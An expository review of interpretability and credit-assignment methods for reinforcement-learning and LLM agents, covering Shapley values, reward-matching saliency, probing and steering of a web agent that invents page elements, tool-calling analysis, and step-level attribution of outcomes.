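The framework explains one state at a time and does not yet explain a whole run. Beechey and colleagues prove that averaging a feature's credit for behaviour or predictions over the states the agent visits, the obvious way to combine them, always gives zero. Credit for outcomes need not average to zero, but they leave open what its average would mean. The exact calculation also doubles in size with every added feature, and they describe a 16-square Minesweeper board, which has 65,536 subsets of features, as roughly the limit.

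Shapley values don't reveal the mechanism behind a choice either, and it is easy to invent one. In 2023, Beechey and colleagues gave a plausible-sounding explanation of why a taxi's $y$ coordinate contributed more to its performance than its $x$ coordinate. Two years later they reported that they had accidentally swapped the two values.

### Matching the action or matching the reward

Yang, Wang and colleagues (2023) make a related argument about saliency maps in *Leveraging Reward Consistency for Interpretable Feature Discovery in Reinforcement Learning*. Most such maps follow a principle the researchers call action matching, which treats a feature as important if the agent needs it to produce the same action. This suits a classifier, which is trained to produce a particular output, but an RL agent is trained to achieve results, and different actions can have the same result. If a car avoids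 a collision equally well by moving left by 0.12 or by 0.15, a map that explains the exact figure may highlight features that don't affect whether the car avoids the collision. Yang and colleagues conclude that action matching explains the neural network rather than the agent's pursuit of reward.

In their alternative, a second network learns a mask that dims parts of the frame. The original policy then chooses an action $\tilde{a}_t$ from the masked frame, and the mask is good if this action earns the same reward as the original action $a_t$:

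$$\tilde{r}_t=-D\big(R(s_t,a_t),\,R(s_t,\tilde{a}_t)\big)$$

The function $D$ measures the distance between the two rewards. A penalty on the mask's size stops the mask from leaving the whole frame visible. Since the environment does not provide gradients from reward back to action, Yang and colleagues train the mask by reinforcement learning as well.

Yang and colleagues compared action matching and reward matching in Duckietown, a driving simulator that rewards a car for speed and for keeping to the right-hand side of its lane. The action-matching map highlighted both white lines at the edges of the road and the yellow line in the middle. The reward-matching map usually highlighted only the right-hand white line. They then removed each line from the road in turn and measured the agent's return over 100 random seeds. The agent did about as well without the yellow line. Its return fell slightly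 without the left-hand white line and sharply without the right-hand one.

The yellow line hardly mattered for the reward, but it did help to reproduce the agent's exact actions. When Yang and colleagues added two more yellow lines, the masked policy matched the original more closely, and when they removed the line, it matched less well. The action-matching map was therefore accurate about the network's output. In the terms of the Shapley framework, the yellow line had some influence on behaviour and almost none on the outcome. Yang and colleagues accept that action matching helps people predict what an agent will do, and they hope the two principles can complement each other.

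Another of their tests is less convincing. They retrained the agent on roads without a yellow line, and the action-matching map still highlighted the line. They take this as proof that the map was wrong, but a network can react to something it didn't see in training.

They also imagine two agents that both move right, one to catch a ball and the other to avoid a different ball. They expect action matching to give the same map for both, but the maps could differ because agents trained on different tasks would have different weights, and dimming the same ball could affect them differently.

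Matching the reward at a single step also misses anything that affects only later rewards. Picking up the key and leaving it both earn 0 at step 0, so a mask could hide the key without changing the immediate reward. Steps with zero reward are common, and in Pong only 1.36% of steps have a nonzero reward. Yang and colleagues offer a version that compares rewards over $K$ steps, which would need $K$ to be at least 6 in the key-and-door game. They show that it works in Duckietown with $K=10$, where the mask highlighted parts of the road further ahead.

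Reward matching and action matching may also differ little in practice in some games. When the policy could see only the highlighted pixels, it scored 2,802 in the racing game Enduro with reward matching and 2,755 with action matching. In Space Invaders, the scores were 738 and 740.

Even a map that matched the reward perfectly would not establish that the agent pursues it. A trained policy doesn't receive the reward as an input. The map shows which features the agent needs to collect reward, and a habit that happens to earn reward could produce the same map as a network that represents the goal. An action value wouldn't establish what the agent expected either, because many different futures add up to the same number. Researchers have proved that, in general, nobody can recover an agent's expected future from such values after ordinary training.

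### Diagnosing failures from traces

Another way to explain a run is to read its record. *From Features to Actions* (Chaduvula, Ho and colleagues, 2026) compared this with feature attribution. The researchers first trained two small models to decide whether a job advertisement was for an IT job. They explained the models' decisions with SHAP, which estimates Shapley values, and LIME, which fits a simple model around one prediction. When they slightly changed the advertisements, the ranking of the important words stayed fairly stable. The rank correlation, where 1 means an identical order, was 0.86 for logistic regression and 0.61 for a small neural network.

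They then collected traces (logs of every action, tool call and observation) from two LLM agents. One used OpenAI's o4-mini on TAU-bench Airline, a set of 50 customer-service tasks such as rebooking flights. The other used GPT-4.1 on AssistantBench, a set of 33 web research tasks. GPT-5 judged whether each trace showed each of six kinds of problem, such as choosing the wrong tool or losing track of the state of the task, and answered yes or no. It was not told whether the run had succeeded.

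Finally, they turned each airline run into a list of these six answers, trained a logistic regression to predict success from the list, and applied SHAP to the regression. The results for the airline tasks were:

| Problem flagged | Failed runs | Successful runs | Mean SHAP value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Actions don't fit the goal | 63% | 42% | 0.473 |
| Loses track of the state | 53% | 19% | 0.422 |
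| Uses a tool incorrectly | 32% | 45% | 0.415 |
| Chooses the wrong tool | 26% | 29% | 0.122 |
| Misses or fails to fix errors | 68% | 68% | 0.115 |
| Departs from its plan | 21% | 13% | 0.090 |

Losing track of the state was 2.7 times as common in failed runs as in successful ones. Runs with this problem succeeded 37.5% of the time, compared with 73.5% for runs without it. Chaduvula and colleagues describe these as slow failures, in which small inconsistencies compound until the agent can't recover. On AssistantBench, GPT-5 flagged a wrong choice of tool in 48% of failed runs and in neither of the two successful ones.

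They conclude that attribution can rank the problems that tend to accompany failure, while traces can show what went wrong in a particular run. The claim about traces is plausible, since a log can show an agent cancelling the wrong booking and a list of six averages cannot. But the experiment is not a fair test of attribution on agents, because they applied SHAP only to a logistic regression whose inputs were GPT-5's six answers. SHAP therefore could not have identified a step in the run. A fairer comparison would apply attribution to the language model at the step where it made its mistake, and check both methods against a known cause.

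There is also reason for some caution about the numbers. The result for losing track of the state is based on 16 runs flagged using GPT-5's judgement, which Chaduvula and colleagues acknowledge is subjective. They report 28 successes and 22 failures on the airline tasks, but their percentages are consistent only with 31 successes and 19 failures. They also report an accuracy of 17.39% for the AssistantBench agent but count 2 successes in 33 tasks, which would be 6%.

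### Behaviour first

A trace can show that an agent lost track of a booking without showing what happened inside the model when it did. Some philosophers still think behaviour is the right place to start. In *Interpretability (Propositional and Mechanistic) Needs Behavior*, Friedman and Duede (2026) criticize attempts to find beliefs, desires and intentions in language models by examining their activations. They argue that researchers should first study what a model does across many realistic settings, then look inside it with hypotheses drawn from that behaviour.

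Their main example is the difference between believing something and merely accepting it. A lawyer may accept that a client is innocent for the purposes of a trial without believing it. Both states guide action, and both may appear in activations as "treated as true", so a probe could easily confuse them. Acceptance varies with the practical stakes, whereas belief responds to evidence and should stay the same across contexts. To tell them apart, a researcher has to vary the stakes and the evidence and see what changes.

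They take the general argument from a 2017 paper by the neuroscientist John Krakauer and colleagues, who thought their field had become too absorbed in neural circuits. One of the paper's examples is a fish that senses its surroundings with a weak electric field. Researchers had studied its response to other fish by applying electrical signals to its whole body. They did not realise that prey produces a much narrower signal until they watched the fish hunt. When they applied narrow signals, they discovered a filtering mechanism that the earlier experiments would have missed.

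Friedman and Duede treat the conversation as a language model's natural setting. Researchers can vary the model's training or instructions, the prompt, the tools available and the amount of earlier text in the context window. Friedman and Duede cite an experiment by Geng and colleagues, who asked models about issues such as banning single-use plastics and then had them choose between disposable and reusable utensils. Without examining activations, Geng and colleagues found that both the models' stated opinions and their choices shifted after the models had debated the issue or read about it.

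The standard reply is that many different internal processes can produce the same behaviour. For example, watching the Pong agent and the agents with hint pixels play did not reveal what they were responding to. Similarly, the philosophers Simon Goldstein and Ben Levinstein, whom Friedman and Duede criticize, consider the behavioural evidence about language models limited, but add that "we have perfect internal access to LLMs".

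Friedman and Duede would answer that watching ordinary play is a weak test. They call for severe tests, which a false hypothesis would almost certainly fail. For example, removing the hint pixels would have exposed the agents that relied on them. This test works well once someone suspects the hint pixels, but a more complicated environment may have thousands of things to remove.

The key-and-door game shows why more tests don't fully solve the problem. An agent that plans its route to the door and an agent with a habit of picking up keys would behave identically in every training level. A level with the door already open might separate them, because the planner could ignore the key. But an agent with a habit of picking up keys only when a closed door is in view could ignore it too. Each new level rules out some mechanisms but leaves others that fit everything the agent has done so far.

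Friedman and Duede accept that behaviour in one context may not carry over to another, and they consider slow, cautious progress a virtue. To some extent, internal evidence may also fail to carry over. It can also mislead when used alone. For example, researchers discovered by watching the robot's arm that the effect of its +x feature was reversed.

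## The view that LLM agents need new methods

Aghzal, Geva and colleagues argue in *Toward Mechanistic Interpretability of LLM Agents* (2026) that behavioural tests are necessary but show only that an agent fails and when. To find out why, researchers have to look inside the network. But they argue that patching, probing and similar tools were shown to work on short, fixed prompts, and depend on assumptions that hold for such prompts but not for agents.

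### Slips and wrong decisions

Aghzal and colleagues divide agent failures into two levels. In a surface-level failure, the model writes something incorrectly. For example, an agent looking up tourist attractions in Hong Kong chose a valid link but left out a closing bracket in the command. The mistake is visible in the text, and researchers have already traced many errors like it to particular parts of a network.

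In a trajectory-level failure, the text is fine but the agent makes a wrong decision. For example, one agent that had to find Cristiano Ronaldo's World Cup statistics on espn.com searched Google for him instead, clicked on his name and ended up on Wikipedia. Other trajectory-level failures include drifting from a goal over a long run and persisting with an approach despite evidence against it. Several steps may go smoothly between the bad decision and the visible failure, so a researcher who studies the step where the run breaks down may be studying the wrong step.

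Aghzal and colleagues accept that some failures will fall between the two levels.

### Four assumptions

A language model should continue "The keys to the cabinet" with "are" and "The key to the cabinet" with "is". Researchers have used pairs like this to find the parts of a model that handle grammatical agreement. The task suits existing tools because it satisfies four assumptions.

*Localizability* means that a few input positions and a few network components, all within one step, account for the behaviour. In the cabinet example, the relevant position is clearly "keys", and the remaining work is to find the components that carry its grammatical number to the verb. A web agent's next click may depend on the task, the page, its own earlier actions and a long list of options, so it's often unclear where to start.

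*Stationarity* means that conditions stay fixed, which gives a researcher a baseline for comparison. The two cabinet sentences line up word for word, with one controlled difference. An agent's context, however, changes after every action, so two steps of a run may have very little in common.

*Temporal locality* means that the network represents a decision at the time the decision appears in its output. Subject-verb agreement involves a single verb, produced at a single point in the output. An agent may instead commit to a plan gradually, so that no single step contains the whole decision.

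A *matching data distribution* means the tool is used on the same kind of data it was fitted to. Sentences about cabinets resemble the ordinary text that most sparse autoencoders are trained on, and a researcher can easily write thousands more to train a probe. Ordinary text contains far fewer examples of tracking a goal across twenty web pages. A probe or steering direction fitted to one agent's prompts may also stop working when the prompts change.

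The position paper lists one more assumption, that the model is a closed system. A web agent might compute the same thing before and after a website is updated, but succeed only before the update. The update affects explanations of the result more than explanations of the agent's choice, as with the road sign whose importance depended on the route ahead. Aghzal and colleagues left this assumption out of their later paper.

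### A web agent that invents page elements

In that later paper, a case study from November 2026, Aghzal and colleagues examined the web agent that had to find a Tesla on CarMax's website. The agent runs on Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a small open-weight language model. Each prompt contained the task, a summary of the page, up to three of the agent's previous steps and a list of available actions. The model had to write one sentence of reasoning and then copy an action from the list.

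Over 300 episodes, the agent took 2,071 actions, and 32.6% of them named page elements that were not on the list. On CarMax, for example, it tried to type into a nonexistent box labelled "Search make, model, or keyword". Many of the invented elements had similarly generic names, such as "Search", "Find" or "Explore".

The researchers used the logit lens to see where these words came from. This method converts the activations at an intermediate layer into the word the network would predict if it stopped there. In the later layers, the predictions converged on generic words for hallucinated actions and on words from the page for valid ones. (At layer 24, the Chinese word for "search" often appeared before the English one.) Aghzal and colleagues interpret this as the model settling on a general strategy without fitting it to the website.

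Next they trained linear probes to tell hallucinated actions from valid ones. At the end of the prompt, before the model had written anything, the best probe reached an AUC of 0.80. This means it would score a hallucinated action higher than a valid one 80% of the time.

They then steered the model by pushing its activations towards the "valid" side of a probe. They tried this at the end of the prompt, at the start of the selector (the string that identifies a page element) and at the start of the selector's value, where the invented name would appear. The best results were:

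| Where they steered | Hallucinations fixed | Valid actions broken |
|---|---|---|
| End of the prompt | 41.5% | 10.8% |
| Start of the selector | 85.4% | 7.0% |
| Start of the selector's value | 46.3% | 10.1% |
| Start of the selector, with the list reformatted | 58.1% | 7.0% |

Steering worked best partway through the action, after the model had written its reasoning. The 85% fix came from steering there, while the early warning came from the end of the prompt, where steering was only about half as effective.

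For the last row, the researchers changed the list of actions from JSON, a structured data format, to a numbered list. The tasks and page elements stayed the same, but the probes became much less accurate and the old steering direction fixed fewer hallucinations. They conclude that the direction is partly tied to the format. The size of the drop is uncertain because the percentages are consistent with samples of only 41 hallucinated actions before the change and 31 after it.

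The search for components responsible for hallucinations was less successful. A language model consists mainly of attention heads, which move information between positions, and feed-forward layers, which process each position separately. Earlier work had reduced hallucinations by strengthening certain attention heads and weakening certain feed-forward layers. Aghzal and colleagues tried dozens of combinations of these changes. The best one tripled the output of every attention head in layer 22 and halved the feed-forward output of layers 22 to 24. It fixed 8.9% of hallucinations and broke 2.4% of valid actions.

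Changing a single component could turn a valid action into an invalid one, but the result didn't look like the model's natural hallucinations, which were plausible names for elements that did not exist. For example, amplifying one feed-forward layer tenfold turned a valid selector value into "VAR-1" followed by a long string of zeros.

This is decent evidence that no single component is responsible, but weaker evidence that the mechanism can't be localized at all, because multiplying the output of whole components is a crude intervention. Steering changed most of the outcomes by adding one direction at one layer and one position. Many components may contribute to that direction, but much of their combined effect seems to pass through it. Aghzal and colleagues reply that the steering result doesn't identify which components or which parts of the input produce the effect.

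They also looked for the part of the input responsible in cases where the model had written "Search". Adding noise to the list of actions cut the probability of "Search" to 0.33, compared with 0.67 when they added noise to the task description. Restoring the original activations at layer 27 then recovered 0.36 of the probability, but layer 27 is the model's last layer, so this may only have put the finished answer back. The experiment shows that the list matters, but not what about it leads the model to invent a search box.

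Even the importance of the list varied. In about half of the valid steps, the agent had used the same selector value earlier in the run. In those steps, corrupting the list did not change the agent's choice, because it could copy the value from its history.

To patch activations between a valid action and a hallucinated one, Aghzal and colleagues needed matched pairs of prompts. They tried to create these by deleting the valid action the model had chosen at the first step and rerunning the model. Only 38% of these deletions produced a hallucination. In the rest, the model chose another valid action. At the next step, the original and altered runs chose the same action 28% of the time, and the pages they had reached differed substantially.

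Finally, they applied a sparse autoencoder with 131,072 features, already trained on the same model. The ten features that best separated hallucinated from valid actions mostly promoted unrelated words. The researchers take this as a sign that autoencoders trained on ordinary text miss what matters in agents, though they tried only one autoencoder at one layer.

### How much of this is due to the loop?

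Each step in the case study starts from a fresh prompt, so a researcher could save all 2,071 prompts and repeat almost every analysis without a browser. The model would compute the same activations, the probes would be just as sensitive to format, and the responsible components would be just as hard to find. The results therefore show that long, cluttered prompts are hard to analyse, but not that acting in a loop causes the difficulty. A model answering questions about a long contract might be just as hard to analyse.

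The evidence about temporal locality is the weakest. The early probe reads the end of a prompt and predicts an action that the model writes in the same step. Similar signals exist in models that aren't acting as agents. Moreno Cencerrado, Gonzalvez Hawthorne and colleagues (2025), in *No Answer Needed*, trained probes on activations from the end of a trivia question and could predict whether the model's answer would be correct. The web agent's prompt also contains the page and the list of actions, so the probe may partly detect pages on which the model tends to go wrong. To show that a commitment builds up over a run, researchers would have to predict the hallucination from activations several steps earlier, before the page had loaded.

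Two of the findings do depend on the loop. First, the agent often copied from its own history, so its earlier behaviour changed what a later experiment could find. Second, the runs diverged, as expected when the experiment forces a different first action. This makes it hard to swap activations between the two runs at, say, step 3. Researchers could still patch at the first step, where the two prompts differ by a single entry in the list. They would want the pairs from the 38% of deletions that led to a hallucination, and replacing the deleted entry with a dummy of equal length would keep the positions aligned.

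It's also doubtful that the case study tests the kind of failure the view is mainly about. The position paper treats invented page elements as a trajectory-level failure because the model commits to a strategy that doesn't suit the website. But a few lines of code can catch the error by checking the action against the list, and the paper itself describes surface-level failures as the ones that can be detected and corrected in the output. No such check would have caught the agent that went to Wikipedia. Existing tools may well struggle with that kind of failure, but the study didn't test them on one.

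The researchers also acknowledge that they studied only one model, with 7 billion parameters, on one type of task, and used only some of the available tools. They do not rule out that another existing method could do better.

### The same tools on cleaner prompts

Research on tool calling, where a language model picks a function such as "get weather" or "send email", suggests that interpretability methods work better when the model chooses an action from a short, tidy prompt. This is the result to expect if clutter is the main problem.

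Wu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Tool Calling is Linearly Readable and Steerable in Language Models*, averaged a model's activations over two or three requests for each tool, then used the difference between two tools' averages to steer the model from one tool to the other. With 15 made-up tools, steering switched the model to the intended tool in 56% to 78% of pairs, depending on the model. For Qwen2.5-7B, the model from the web-agent study, the rate was 73%, compared with 1% without steering. In two smaller models, they also used patching to find a few attention heads and feed-forward layers that partly determined the choice of tool. This kind of localization failed on the web agent.

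Matched pairs are easy to make in this setting too. *How Do Agentic LLMs Decide to Call Tools?* (2026) uses pairs of prompts that differ in the verb of the request, so that one leads to a tool call and the other to a written reply. Copying the activations at one late layer and one position was enough to produce a tool call in every held-out prompt. A late layer at the final position will already contain much of the decision, so the perfect score is weak evidence of how the model reached that decision.

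Probes for tool errors can also still work after some changes in the data. Yeats, Kennedy and colleagues (2026), in *The Calls are Coming from Inside the Model*, trained probes on certain types of error, such as a wrong value, and tested them on other types, such as an invented tool name. In many of the models, the AUC stayed above 0.75. But all the prompts were clean, single requests, so the experiment doesn't address the worry about reformatting.

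Performance falls as the setting gets more realistic. On tools from real services, Wu and colleagues' success rate with Qwen2.5-7B ranged from 57% for an airline's tools to 23% for a more varied collection. In *Looking Is Not Picking*, Chen (2026) studied 198 cases in which a model chose the wrong tool and found that the right tool had received the most attention in 80% of them. Boosting that attention further, or steering the model towards the right tool, fixed 91% of the failures, but both methods require knowing the right tool in advance. Chen also built a version without this requirement, which improved tool choice on single requests but did not yet transfer to a multi-turn loop. The failure to transfer fits Aghzal and colleagues' view, but it could also be due to longer prompts.

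Some simple tools are still useful on long records. In *A Mechanistic Study of Automated Failure Attribution in LLM-based Agentic Systems*, Zheng, Wu and colleagues (2026) gave language models complete transcripts of failed runs and trained linear probes to find the step responsible. In runs averaging 9 steps, a probe on Qwen2.5-7B found the exact step 47.6% of the time, while the best method of asking the same model directly found it 14.3% of the time. In runs averaging 29 steps, the figures were 28.6% and 7.1%. The model was reading about mistakes it hadn't made, so these results don't show that an agent represents its own mistake while making it.

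Some tools also explain little in ordinary conversations. In *Would this change your answer?* (2026), Karvonen, Ong and colleagues tested whether three tools that read activations, including sparse autoencoders, could help an AI system predict how a model would respond to an edited prompt. About 91% of the prompts came from ordinary chats. The system predicted no better with any of the tools than it did by just reading the transcript. The shortfall that Aghzal and colleagues found may therefore be partly a general weakness of these tools.

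### A test of whether existing methods are enough

In their experiment, Karvonen and colleagues judged an explanation by the predictions it supports, which suggests how to settle whether LLM agents need new methods. A similar test for agents would need failures like the detour to Wikipedia, on websites that researchers can save and restart from any step. A researcher would use existing tools to identify the step and the representation responsible for a failed run, then predict which change to the page, the history or the activations would prevent the failure. Rerunning the agent many times with and without the change would show whether the prediction was right.

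Existing methods would be enough if these predictions were clearly more accurate than those of someone who had only read the transcript, and if they held up across several models, unfamiliar websites and reformatted prompts. Karvonen and colleagues excluded patching and steering because a predictor could use them to approximate the experiment. Here, researchers could use both to form the explanation, as long as the final test used new runs. Aghzal and colleagues call for something similar, a benchmark with a specified environment and a known cause for each failure.

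The test would also need to compare an agent's context with static prompts that are equally long and cluttered. If the tools did badly on both, the remedy would be better methods for long inputs of any kind. If they did well on the static prompts but got worse as an agent's own actions accumulated in its context, Aghzal and colleagues would be right that agents themselves need new methods.

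## Tracing an outcome to the step that caused it

Integrated gradients divides a network's output among parts of its input, and the shares add up to the whole. Someone investigating the web agent that ended up on Wikipedia might want to divide the run's failure among its steps in the same way.

People often confuse three questions about an outcome. In the key-and-door game, the first is what in the input made the agent open the door. A saliency map at step 5 would highlight the door. The second is which actions led to the reward. The answer must include picking up the key at step 0, which the map at step 5 leaves out unless the key is still on screen. The third is which past reward trained the agent to pick up keys. In the Q-learning example, one could point to the successful runs that carried the value back from the door. This is much harder in a neural network, because each update changes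 weights that many states share.

### Advantage as a share of the outcome

For the question about actions, the advantage is the natural candidate. The return of any run splits exactly into three parts:

$$G_0=V^\pi(s_0)+\sum_t\gamma^tA^\pi(s_t,a_t)+\sum_t\gamma^t\big(r_t+\gamma V^\pi(s_{t+1})-Q^\pi(s_t,a_t)\big)$$

The first part is the return the policy would get on average from the start. The second is the credit for each action. The third is luck, meaning how much better or worse the environment responded than expected. In the key-and-door game there is no luck. If the policy picks up the key half the time, the return of a successful run is half starting value and half the advantage of picking up the key. Every later step gets zero credit, including opening the door, because the policy always opens the door when it has the key.

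The shares add up, but they can still be misleading. Suppose a second key lies at step 2, either key opens the door, and there is no discounting. If the policy picks up each key half the time, whatever it did before, the starting value is 0.75.

| What the agent does | Advantage at the first key | Advantage at the second key | Return |
|---|---|---|---|
| Takes both keys | 0.25 | 0 | 1 |
| Skips the first, takes the second | −0.25 | 0.5 | 1 |
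| Skips both | −0.25 | −0.5 | 0 |

When the agent takes both keys, the first gets all the credit only because it came first. Deleting one step at a time does no better, because the remaining key still opens the door, so neither key appears to matter.

A policy that repairs its own mistakes causes a similar problem. If the policy always takes the second key after missing the first, skipping the first has an advantage of zero. That is correct, because the skip doesn't change the outcome. But a developer looking for the agent's mistakes would miss this one, which would reduce reward if the second key weren't there.

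### States where the choice matters

Amir and Amir (2018), in *HIGHLIGHTS*, look for important states rather than important actions. They measure a state's importance by the gap between its best and worst action:

$$I(s)=\max_aQ^\pi(s,a)-\min_aQ^\pi(s,a)$$

In the game with one key, the importance of step 0 is 0.59 even if the agent always picks up the key, in which case the advantage is zero. The measure doesn't solve the problem of repair, though. If there are two keys and the agent always takes the second after missing the first, the importance of the first key is also zero.

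Amir and Amir used the measure to make short videos of agents playing Ms. Pac-Man. Each video had five clips from around the most important states in 50 games. They asked 40 people to pick the better of two agents. The odds of a correct choice were 2.4 times as high with these clips as with random clips, and 12 times as high as with clips from the start of play. In a second experiment with 48 people, avoiding similar clips helped further when the two agents were close in ability.

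This is good evidence that the videos help people judge agents, but Amir and Amir did not test whether the chosen states had determined the scores. They also note that the worst action may be one the agent would never consider. A poorly trained agent, they add, may have inaccurate action values and so miss states people would find important. *I Don't Think So* (2021) adds that two agents of very different ability can produce similar videos if they act alike in the important states.

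A related approach calls a state critical when one action is worth much more than the others. In *Establishing Appropriate Trust via Critical States* (2018), a person reviews what a robot does in its critical states before using the robot. If the robot later reaches a state the person considers critical but did not see in the review, the person should take control. This is a sensible use of the measure because it only requires identifying states where the choice of action matters, not determining what caused a past outcome.

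### Dividing up the return

Both measures need action values. *RUDDER* (Arjona-Medina, Gillhofer and colleagues, 2018) uses records of complete runs to learn which steps deserve credit. It trains an LSTM, a recurrent network with a memory, to predict after every step what the run's total return will be. The change in that prediction becomes the step's reward.

With one key, no discounting, and an agent that picks up the key half the time, the prediction would start at 0.5, jump to 1 when the agent takes the key, and stay there. This moves the reward from the door to the key. Arjona-Medina and colleagues prove that, in the ideal case, the new reward for a step equals, on average, the difference between successive action values, and that every action keeps its original advantage. Their method, return decomposition, therefore has the same problem with spare keys and repairs.

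It also has its own difficulty, which they call explaining away. If the screen at step 5 shows the agent carrying the key, a network can predict the return from that frame without using step 0. The later frame then masks the earlier cause, much as the saliency map at the door highlights the door. They address this by giving the LSTM the differences between successive steps, so that picking up the key is visible mainly at the step when it happens.

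RUDDER is a method for speeding up training, and most of the paper's evidence concerns training. Agents trained with RUDDER finished with higher scores than agents trained with ordinary PPO in 29 of 52 Atari games and lower scores in the other 23. It helped most in games with long delays between actions and rewards, such as Bowling, where it moved the reward from the end of the episode to the actions that steered the ball into the pins.

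Faster learning is only weak evidence that the right steps got the credit. Arjona-Medina and colleagues prove that even a poor redistribution of the return across steps leaves the best policies unchanged. One later method, described in *Episodic Return Decomposition by Difference of Implicitly Assigned Sub-Trajectory Reward* (2023), gives every step an equal share of the return. This may be usable for training, but it doesn't show which steps caused the outcome of a particular run.

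RUDDER is relevant to the question of which reward trained a habit. Once the LSTM has learned that keys matter, a single success can directly reward picking up the key, without passing value back through the steps in between. This changes how future habits form, but it does not trace a habit in a finished network back to particular training runs.

### Predicting the result from the whole episode

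*EDGE* (Guo, Wu and colleagues, 2021) also predicts the result from records of complete episodes, but does so to explain a trained agent, and it needs no access to the agent's network. A recurrent network encodes each step, and a Gaussian process, a statistical model of how data points vary together, captures similarities between steps and between episodes. A linear model then predicts the final reward, and its weight on each time step is taken as that step's importance.

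To test an explanation, they replay a recorded episode up to the longest unbroken stretch of important steps, take random actions during that stretch, and then let the agent finish the game. The score is

$$\log\frac{l}{T}-\log\frac{|d|}{d_{\max}},$$

where $l$ is the length of the stretch, $T$ the length of the episode, $d$ the change in the final reward and $d_{\max}$ the largest possible change. A low score means that a short disruption changed the result a lot. EDGE had the best scores in all three games they tested: Pong and two contests between simulated humanoids.

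They then looked for important time steps shared by 2,000 winning episodes and forced the agent to act randomly at the top 30 in new games. Its win rate changed by the following number of percentage points:

| Method that chose the steps | Pong | You-Shall-Not-Pass | Kick-And-Defend |
|---|---|---|---|
| EDGE | −65.5 | −35.1 | −43.5 |
| RUDDER | −19.9 | −32.5 | −21.8 |
| Saliency | −30.3 | −29.3 | −37.9 |
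| Attention | −25.3 | −33.9 | −41.2 |

EDGE is far ahead of the best alternative in Pong but only slightly ahead in the other two games. The test also measures the steps at which an agent is easy to disrupt, which isn't quite the same as measuring the steps that decided a recorded game. A random action just before the ball arrives will often lose the point, however well the agent had played until then.

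In a lost episode of Pong, EDGE highlighted the last few steps, where the agent misses the ball. Guo and colleagues conclude that the agent lost because it was caught out of position. If so, the mistake was whatever took it out of position earlier in the episode, and EDGE seems to have highlighted the result of that mistake rather than the mistake itself.

A harder test is whether changing the highlighted steps can turn a loss into a win. Guo and colleagues replayed each lost episode up to ten times, taking random actions at five consecutive important steps, and saved the actions that led to a win. When the agent reused these actions in new games, its win rate rose by 2.8 percentage points in Pong, 2.9 in You-Shall-Not-Pass and 1.2 in Kick-And-Defend. The gains were small, but random search may have missed good actions, and the saved ones applied only in states nearly identical to the original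 ones.

### What drove an LLM agent's action

An LLM agent's context contains a written history, so researchers can measure how each part of it affects the next action. Qian, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *The Why Behind the Action*, call this agentic attribution. They divide the history into components $C_1, C_2,\dots$, such as a user's message, a search result or a retrieved memory. They then reveal the components one at a time and measure how much each raises the log-probability of the action $a_T$ that the agent eventually took:

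$$g_i=\log p(a_T\mid C_1,\dots,C_i)-\log p(a_T\mid C_1,\dots,C_{i-1})$$

The calculation resembles RUDDER's but uses the probability of an action in place of the return. It therefore identifies what in the history drove an action, even though that action may have made no difference to whether the task succeeded.

Within the highest-scoring components, the researchers rank sentences by the sum of two numbers. The first is how much the action's log-probability falls when they remove the sentence. The second is the action's log-probability given only that sentence, compared with its log-probability given the full context.

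In one case, a financial assistant instructed to be frugal recommended a $1,000 chair. The method traced the recommendation to an earlier message in which the user described buying an expensive laptop against the assistant's advice. The highest-ranked sentence was about earning back $800 by editing video on the laptop. In another case, an agent wrongly answered "Belarus" to a research question, and the method traced the error to a Belarusian title in its first search results.

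Qian and colleagues tested the ranking of sentences on nine runs of Llama-3.1-70B, eight of which they designed themselves. The top-ranked sentence was correct 94.4% of the time, compared with 83.3% for removing one sentence at a time. A sentence counted as correct if all five human annotators had picked it as a likely influence. The score therefore measures how well the method's choices match people's judgments of what looks like a reason. A method that found a real influence no annotator had thought of would have scored lower.

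Chen, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Long-Horizon Agent Trajectory Attribution*, built a much larger benchmark, published in August 2026, with 1,351 runs. Each run ends in an action that serves the user's task, an unsafe action or a refusal, and has one component labelled as the main cause. They tested the incremental method of Qian and colleagues and a leave-one-out method, which removes each component in turn. The incremental method ranked the labelled cause first in 36.9% of runs and leave-one-out did so in 53.7%. Both did worse when other components came between the cause and the action:

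| Final behaviour | Position of the cause | Incremental | Leave-one-out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Serves the task | Just before | 100% | 100% |
| Serves the task | Further back | 46.9% | 12.0% |
| Unsafe action | Just before | 41.3% | 85.2% |
| Unsafe action | Further back | 30.1% | 36.8% |
| Refusal | Just before | 18.0% | 94.6% |
| Refusal | Further back | 12.7% | 44.6% |

The perfect scores in the first row mean little, because the only candidates were the system prompt and the user's request. The labelled cause of an action that serves the task is typically the user's request, but by the time the agent acts, its own earlier steps may have repeated what the user wanted. Removing the request would then change little, which could explain the 12%.

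But the labels don't come from causal tests either. A language model helped write them and another checked them, with some human review. Chen and colleagues accept that some runs may have other plausible explanations. So when a method's answer differs from a label, either could be wrong.

### Successful and failing steps

*From Actions to Understanding* uses final rewards to label the steps of a run. The researchers restarted an agent from each step several times and averaged the final rewards. They then used conformal prediction, a statistical method that limits the rate of labelling errors, to mark steps as successful or failing with at most 10% of either kind mislabelled. They left a step unlabelled if neither label clearly fitted. Finally, they trained linear probes to predict the labels from the activations of Llama-2-7B.

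The probes were 83% to 100% accurate on familiar tasks in ScienceWorld, a text game about school science, and 60% to 95% accurate on household tasks in ALFWorld. The ALFWorld figures are all multiples of 5%, which suggests only about 20 test examples per step.

The average reward from a step onward estimates the state value, though, not the advantage. If an agent skips the only key at step 0, every later step would get a failing label, even though the agent made no further mistakes. To locate the mistake, the researchers would have to look for the step where the average fell. The probes also did very well at step 2, before the agent had much chance to go wrong, so they may partly detect which tasks are hard. Steering towards the "success" direction at step 3 raised the agent's accuracy by just 1.1%.

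### Resampling the reasoning

Researchers can also restart a model partway through the text it writes before it answers. In *Thought Anchors*, Bogdan, Macar and colleagues (2025) studied 20 solutions to maths problems by a 14-billion-parameter reasoning model, half of them correct. The solutions averaged 144 sentences. For each sentence, they had the model continue 100 times from just before it and 100 times from just after it. From the first set, they kept the continuations in which the model replaced the sentence with one of different meaning, then measured how far the distribution of final answers differed from that in the second set.

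In one problem, a model must find how many binary digits the base-16 number 66666 has. The model first counts four bits for each of the five digits, which would give 20, but the leading digit needs only three, so the correct answer is 19. In sentence 13, the model writes that it will convert the number to decimal, and the share of continuations that reach the correct answer rises sharply. An older method, which interrupts the model and forces an immediate answer, misses the importance of this sentence because the model hasn't done the conversion yet.

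Across the data set as well, forcing an answer made calculations look most important, whereas resampling gave more weight to sentences that set out a plan or reconsidered an earlier step. A calculation is often necessary but already determined by an earlier choice.

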